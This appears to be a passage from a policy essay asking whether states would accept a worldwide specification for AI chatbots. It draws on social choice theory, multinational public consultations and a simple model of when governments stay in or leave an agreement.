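The more serious objection is about whose consent counts. OpenAI's red lines cover persecution and mass surveillance as well as weapons and terrorism. Dropping the first two would make the core easier for repressive governments to accept but would remove the protection their citizens probably need most. Keeping the terms but letting each government define them would protect citizens little better, since China accepted UNESCO's text against mass surveillance without giving up its camera networks.

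Negotiators could add a rule that every chatbot must tell users when the law has made it leave something out. Each government could keep its own restrictions, and countries wouldn't have to agree on what a truthful answer about each other's history looks like. Governments that are open about their speech laws could accept this rule fairly easily, but it would be much harder to accept for a government whose censorship works best when people don't notice it.

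## Would states accept a specification aggregated from the whole world?

A worldwide specification would need a procedure for combining the conflicting preferences of billions of people into one text. Each government would then decide whether to follow it. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, is a good guide to the procedure but less helpful on whether governments would follow the result, since they can reject it.

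### What social choice theory offers

AI developers already combine people's conflicting judgements, mostly without deliberately choosing a method. When they train a model on choices between answers made by people they hired, they usually train a second model to predict those choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under idealised conditions, this second model ranks answers exactly as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, would. The rule scores an answer by how likely a random person is to prefer it to a random alternative. Answers that hardly anyone objects to score well, so a bland answer can beat one that many people love and many others hate.

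Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, want developers to choose the rule for combining preferences deliberately, because it can decide the result. In one of their examples, 23 people rank three options. Borda's rule picks C. An instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places, picks A. A third respectable method picks B. Because 12 people prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C and 15 prefer C to A, a majority prefers another option whichever one wins.

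No cleverer rule gets rid of this problem entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a rule for combining rankings of three or more options cannot have all of these properties:

- it works whatever rankings people submit, and always produces a complete and consistent ranking
- if everybody prefers A to B, so does the result
- the result for A and B depends only on how people rank those two
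- no single person dictates the result

Designers usually give up the third property, which leaves many reasonable rules but no uniquely correct one.

The theory also assumes that the voters and the options are already settled, but for a worldwide specification both would be disputed. Conitzer and colleagues suggest a randomly selected citizens' assembly or elected representatives, and note that small children would need somebody to speak for them. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, think that some groups' preferences may deserve more weight at some stages of development. They think a democratic process should set those weights too, perhaps through a council advised by experts, but somebody would then have to choose the council. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, accept that this problem has no clean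 solution, because the authority to found a procedure cannot come from the procedure itself.

People could vote on sample answers, general principles or whole texts. Sample answers are easy to judge, but someone then has to work out which rule the votes support. Principles are easier to turn into a specification, but two people can both vote for "fairness" and mean different things.

Whoever drafts the options also has power. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52 percent prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If somebody lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its vote splits in half and the Indian restaurant wins with 48 percent. A drafter could do the same to a popular clause by offering two nearly identical versions. Some voting rules resist this trick, but the Borda count does not.

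### When majorities contradict themselves

Some clauses in a specification constrain each other. Suppose three countries vote on three clauses for chatbots, and a law somewhere forbids chatbots from saying they have left anything out.

| | Obey local law | Tell users about every omission | Serve every country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | Yes | No | Yes |
| Country Y | Yes | Yes | No |
| Country Z | No | Yes | Yes |
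| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each country's position is consistent. X would give up the notices, Y would withdraw from the country with the secrecy law, and Z would break that law. Yet each clause passes by two votes to one, and the resulting text requires a chatbot to operate in that country and both obey and break its secrecy law. It would be useless for the guaranteed safe AI framework described earlier, because no system could satisfy it.

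Aggregating numerical clauses can produce the same kind of inconsistency. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) describes three experts who estimate a country's workforce, its output per worker and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's figures are consistent. But the median estimates of 26 million workers and €106,000 per worker multiply to €2,756 billion, while the median GDP estimate is €2,900 billion.

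Dietrich and List prove that this problem arises whenever three or more issues constrain each other in this way. No rule can do all of the following: accept every consistent set of views, always give a consistent result, treat all participants equally, be neutral between two rival positions, decide each issue only on people's views about that issue, and keep its result when one more person comes to agree with it. They consider the last two conditions the least essential.

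Negotiators could therefore stop voting clause by clause and choose the consistent text that involves the fewest disagreements with everyone's positions. In the example above, this produces a three-way tie between the countries' own positions, and a tie-breaker would decide the matter. (*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists tie-breakers among the unsolved problems of writing an AI constitution.)

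Considering the whole text together also creates opportunities to manipulate the result. On a single numerical question, the median is hard to manipulate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. If the result is the average, the first rater can lower it from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but the median stays at 6 whatever that rater reports. For linked issues, Dietrich and List show that no rule can prevent manipulation and also meet the first four of their conditions. A foreign ministry might look for ways to manipulate the result, though an ordinary survey participant probably wouldn't bother.

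Aggregation works best when a question has a true answer. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that about 800 visitors to an English agricultural fair had guessed the weight of an ox, and that their median guess, 1,207 pounds, was 9 pounds too high. Pooled judgement might similarly help predict which safety tests will catch a dangerous model, if the judges know something about the subject and don't all make the same mistake. How frankly a chatbot should discuss religion is a different kind of question, because no later measurement can show which answer was right.

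Using Denmark as their example, Beltoft and colleagues propose that a national AI constitution mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision keeps the minority's wording beside the majority's, with equal standing, much as courts publish dissenting opinions. To qualify, a disagreement has to survive informed discussion, be held by a group and not just by individuals, and concern values rather than facts. An underdetermined provision leaves a question, such as what to do when countries' laws conflict, to be resolved when the model is in use. This approach is more honest than announcing a consensus that doesn't exist, but the developer or operator still has to decide what the model does about a contested provision.

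In a computer simulation, their process still worked when half the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that three-quarters of the deliberating body had good intentions. That condition would be harder to meet in a worldwide body if governments appointed its members.

### Asking people in many countries

OpenAI has come fairly close to using international opinion to write a specification. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several prompts. A model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. In response, OpenAI changed some of its rules and left others alone after an internal review.

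About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has roughly 4 percent of the world's people, so Americans had about eight times their proportional weight. Everyone also had to read English. The 80 percent is therefore weak evidence of worldwide agreement. It is also an average, which can be high even if a whole country rejects a few clauses.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports on six rounds of structured discussion that the non-profit held in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries. Participants widely supported transparency, explanations of automated decisions and ways to challenge them. Other preferences differed by region, culture and experience, and the organisation concluded that AI needs pluralistic design instead of one set of rules for everyone. 58 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than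 their local elected representatives, a result that would worry most governments.

Stanford's researchers have consulted fewer people but given them more time, along with briefing papers and experts to question. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes discussions about chatbots among 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The organisers treated these as four national deliberations, so they did not have to decide how much weight to give each country.

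*People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports on a discussion of AI agents among 503 Americans and Indians in November 2025. Participants were cautious about medical and financial uses but more open to them with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. They also liked the idea of agents that adapt to a user's culture, preferably by asking about it first. This would localize AI for each person instead of each country, and no government would need to decide what the local norms are.

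The largest exercise is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, for which an AI interviewer questioned Claude users. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* gives the exact number as 80,508, in 159 countries and 70 languages. Even a larger sample of Claude users would leave out people who can't use Claude or don't want to. The questions were also about people's hopes and fears, which are much less specific than the wording of a clause in a specification.

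All of these organisers consulted individuals, and no government had promised to follow the answers. An article in Fortune (2023) went further, proposing that a global citizens' assembly agree on a universal bill of rights for AI and that local assemblies write the detailed policies. Governments would still have to let the policies take effect.

### When would a state stay?

There is no world government to force states to keep to a common specification. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the same difficulty with environmental treaties, which must serve their members' own interests because no third party can enforce them.

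A simple condition captures the basic choice. Put a clause on a scale from 0 to 10. Let *t* be the position of the common text, *p* the position a state prefers and *c* the cost to that state of its outside option, which here means running its own model. The state stays if

|*t* − *p*| ≤ *c*

In words, it accepts the text if the distance from what it wants is no more than the cost of leaving.

Three invented countries, A, B and C, disagree about a clause on how openly chatbots discuss politics and religion. On a scale where 10 is the most open, A prefers 2, B prefers 5 and C prefers 9. Running their own models would cost them 2, 4 and 6 respectively.

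| Case | Text | A: distance, cost | B: distance, cost | C: distance, cost | Who leaves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per country, median wins | 5 | 3, 2 | 0, 4 | 4, 6 | A |
| One vote per person, with most people living in A | 2 | 0, 2 | 3, 4 | 7, 6 | C |
| One vote per country, own models cost half as much | 5 | 3, 1 | 0, 2 | 4, 3 | A and C |

Changing whose views count only changes which countries leave. But all three countries would accept any text between 3 and 4, and neither vote produces one. A good aggregation rule can therefore fail to produce an agreement that ordinary negotiators might reach.

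If states would lose half as much by leaving, A will no longer accept anything above 3 and C will no longer accept anything below 6, so no text is acceptable to both. If small companies can train respectable models, as Motif did in South Korea, more governments may be in this position than a few years ago. Even in the first case, if A leaves, B and C will probably settle between 5 and 9, which makes it harder for A to return.

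The same countries have much less trouble with a ban on helping people make weapons of mass destruction. On a scale where 10 is the strictest, A and B prefer 10 and C prefers 9. Either voting rule sets the text at 10, only 1 away from C's preference, and all three countries stay in every case, including when their own models cost half as much.

Now suppose the two clauses come as one package, with one vote per country and the original costs. A is 3 away from the text on openness and 0 away on weapons. The total of 3 exceeds its cost of 2, so A leaves the package, including the weapons ban that it fully supports. A could still apply the ban to its own model, but it would have no obligation to the other countries to do so.

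Economists have found similar effects in models of international cooperation. Alesina, Angeloni and Etro, in *International Unions*, show that requiring the same policy everywhere makes a union smaller and can keep new members out, while more flexible rules reduce the problem. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that the common view that an agreement with more members must demand less of them depends on assuming that all members must set their policies at the same level. Both results favour separate clauses, or national versions of the contested ones.

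### What the example omits

Real governments can bargain, so B and C could move the text to 4, or leave it at 5 and offer A chips and training worth at least one point. They could also pressure A. If a chip supplier threatened an embargo that meant A would lose 3 points by leaving instead of 2, A would stay. The threat might work only for a while, though, since the American order of June 2026 prompted France and India to look for ways to depend less on American models.

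The condition also assumes that a state cares only about the text and not about who wrote it. A government might reject a clause it fully agreed with because it did not trust the survey behind it or feared that the next vote would change it. A government may also accept a text it dislikes because its allies have accepted it.

A's calculation also omits harm to everyone else. If A leaves the package and someone uses its model to design a dangerous virus, people in B and C may die. B and C therefore have good reason to concede on openness to keep A in the weapons ban, or to offer the ban separately.

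Finally, a state could remain in the agreement without complying. Inspectors could test a public chatbot, but they would find it much harder to detect a retrained copy of an open-weight model on a ministry's own computers. Barrett's models suggest that self-enforcing treaties achieve little when many countries are involved, even if none can hide violations.

### For and against a worldwide text

The best argument for a worldwide specification is that much of the world will live under shared rules anyway, written by a few companies. The Collective Intelligence Project warns that without an alternative, "private defaults become global rules". National models have not offered much of an alternative, since those tested mostly reflect the same outlook as foreign models. Even a badly designed worldwide vote would give users some influence over the rules. People's values also usually differ more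 within countries than between them, so nationality is a poor guide to who agrees with whom.

Separate national systems could also make conflict worse. The Policy Center for the New South's *Internationally Fragmented Data Could Lead to Geopolitically Antagonistic AI* (2026) warns that models trained on separate national data may give conflicting answers and deepen mistrust between governments. Conitzer and colleagues accept that it can make sense for each country to build a system from its own citizens' feedback, but worry about how AI systems with competing goals would interact. Governments do have some common ground. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists protecting human rights and children among the recurring themes of the UN's dialogue in Geneva.

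The best argument against a single global specification is that its mistakes would spread everywhere. Suppose it required chatbots to respond to suicidal users in a way that turned out to do harm. If every country followed the same rule, nobody could see from another country's results that a different rule worked better. A group that gained control of the procedure for writing the specification would also control the rules for the whole world.

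Minorities would have particular reason to worry. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that when the public writes an AI constitution by choosing principles, this amounts to a kind of majority rule. A worldwide majority might well want chatbots to discourage gay relationships, and a gay user in Spain would have no national version to fall back on. Supporters could answer that fixed rights would protect him, but somebody would have to choose those rights without simply counting preferences.

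For most of what people discuss with chatbots, the argument against a global specification seems stronger. When countries have different rules on politics, religion and family life, they can learn from each other and correct their own. The argument is weak against a ban on help with biological weapons, because no country would learn anything useful by allowing such help. The fear of antagonistic national models is plausible but harder to weigh. So far it is mostly a prediction, and a rule against models deceiving each other's users might address it without a common position on religion.

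### Five governments

No government has been presented with a specification like this, so applying the condition means inferring from how governments have acted on other issues. The estimates below assume a moderately open clause on politics and religion and, separately, a strict ban on helping people make weapons of mass destruction.

**China** would probably refuse the openness clause. Its own rules are far from the middle of the scale, and it would lose little by staying out because it already has strong models. One vote per person would give Chinese citizens about a sixth of the total, but the government is unlikely to let a survey of them overrule the Party. China could accept the weapons ban without giving up much, but it would find foreign inspection of its models harder to accept.

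The **European Union** would probably stay in both. European models are behind the best ones, so leaving would put it at a disadvantage, and most member states already allow much political and religious speech. Its main concern might be whether the specification set a minimum or a ceiling, because a ceiling could force the EU to weaken the AI Act's stricter rules, which its parliament would surely resist.

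**India** would probably stay, especially if the agreement guaranteed access to models. It would lose more by leaving than its number of national projects suggests, since its government kept asking for Mythos 5 after losing access to it. It could also benefit from one vote per person, because it has more than a sixth of the world's people. The dispute over Gemini suggests that India would object to some answers about its leaders, though it might accept them if politicians everywhere were treated evenly.

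The **Gulf states** are harder to predict. Their positions on religion and on criticism of rulers are far from those of a moderately open text, and their populations are so small that one vote per person would give them almost no influence. But their own models are weaker than the ones they buy, and they need American chips. They would most likely accept the weapons ban and ask for an exception on speech. If they didn't get one, they might sign anyway and have a supplier adjust what local users see.

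The **United States** would probably not stay, although the condition predicts that it would if it really were close to the openness clause. It might be closer to that clause than any of the others, but it also has the best models to fall back on. In New Delhi its chief representative rejected global governance of AI altogether, and an American government would be very unlikely to let a worldwide vote in which Americans had 4 percent of the weight set rules for American companies. It might accept the weapons ban as a voluntary standard, particularly if an American agency had helped to write it.

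If these guesses are right, the two governments most likely to refuse the openness clause are the United States and China, whose companies make nearly all the leading models. The EU and India could still require chatbots in their own markets to comply with it, if American and Chinese developers thought those markets were worth a separate version.
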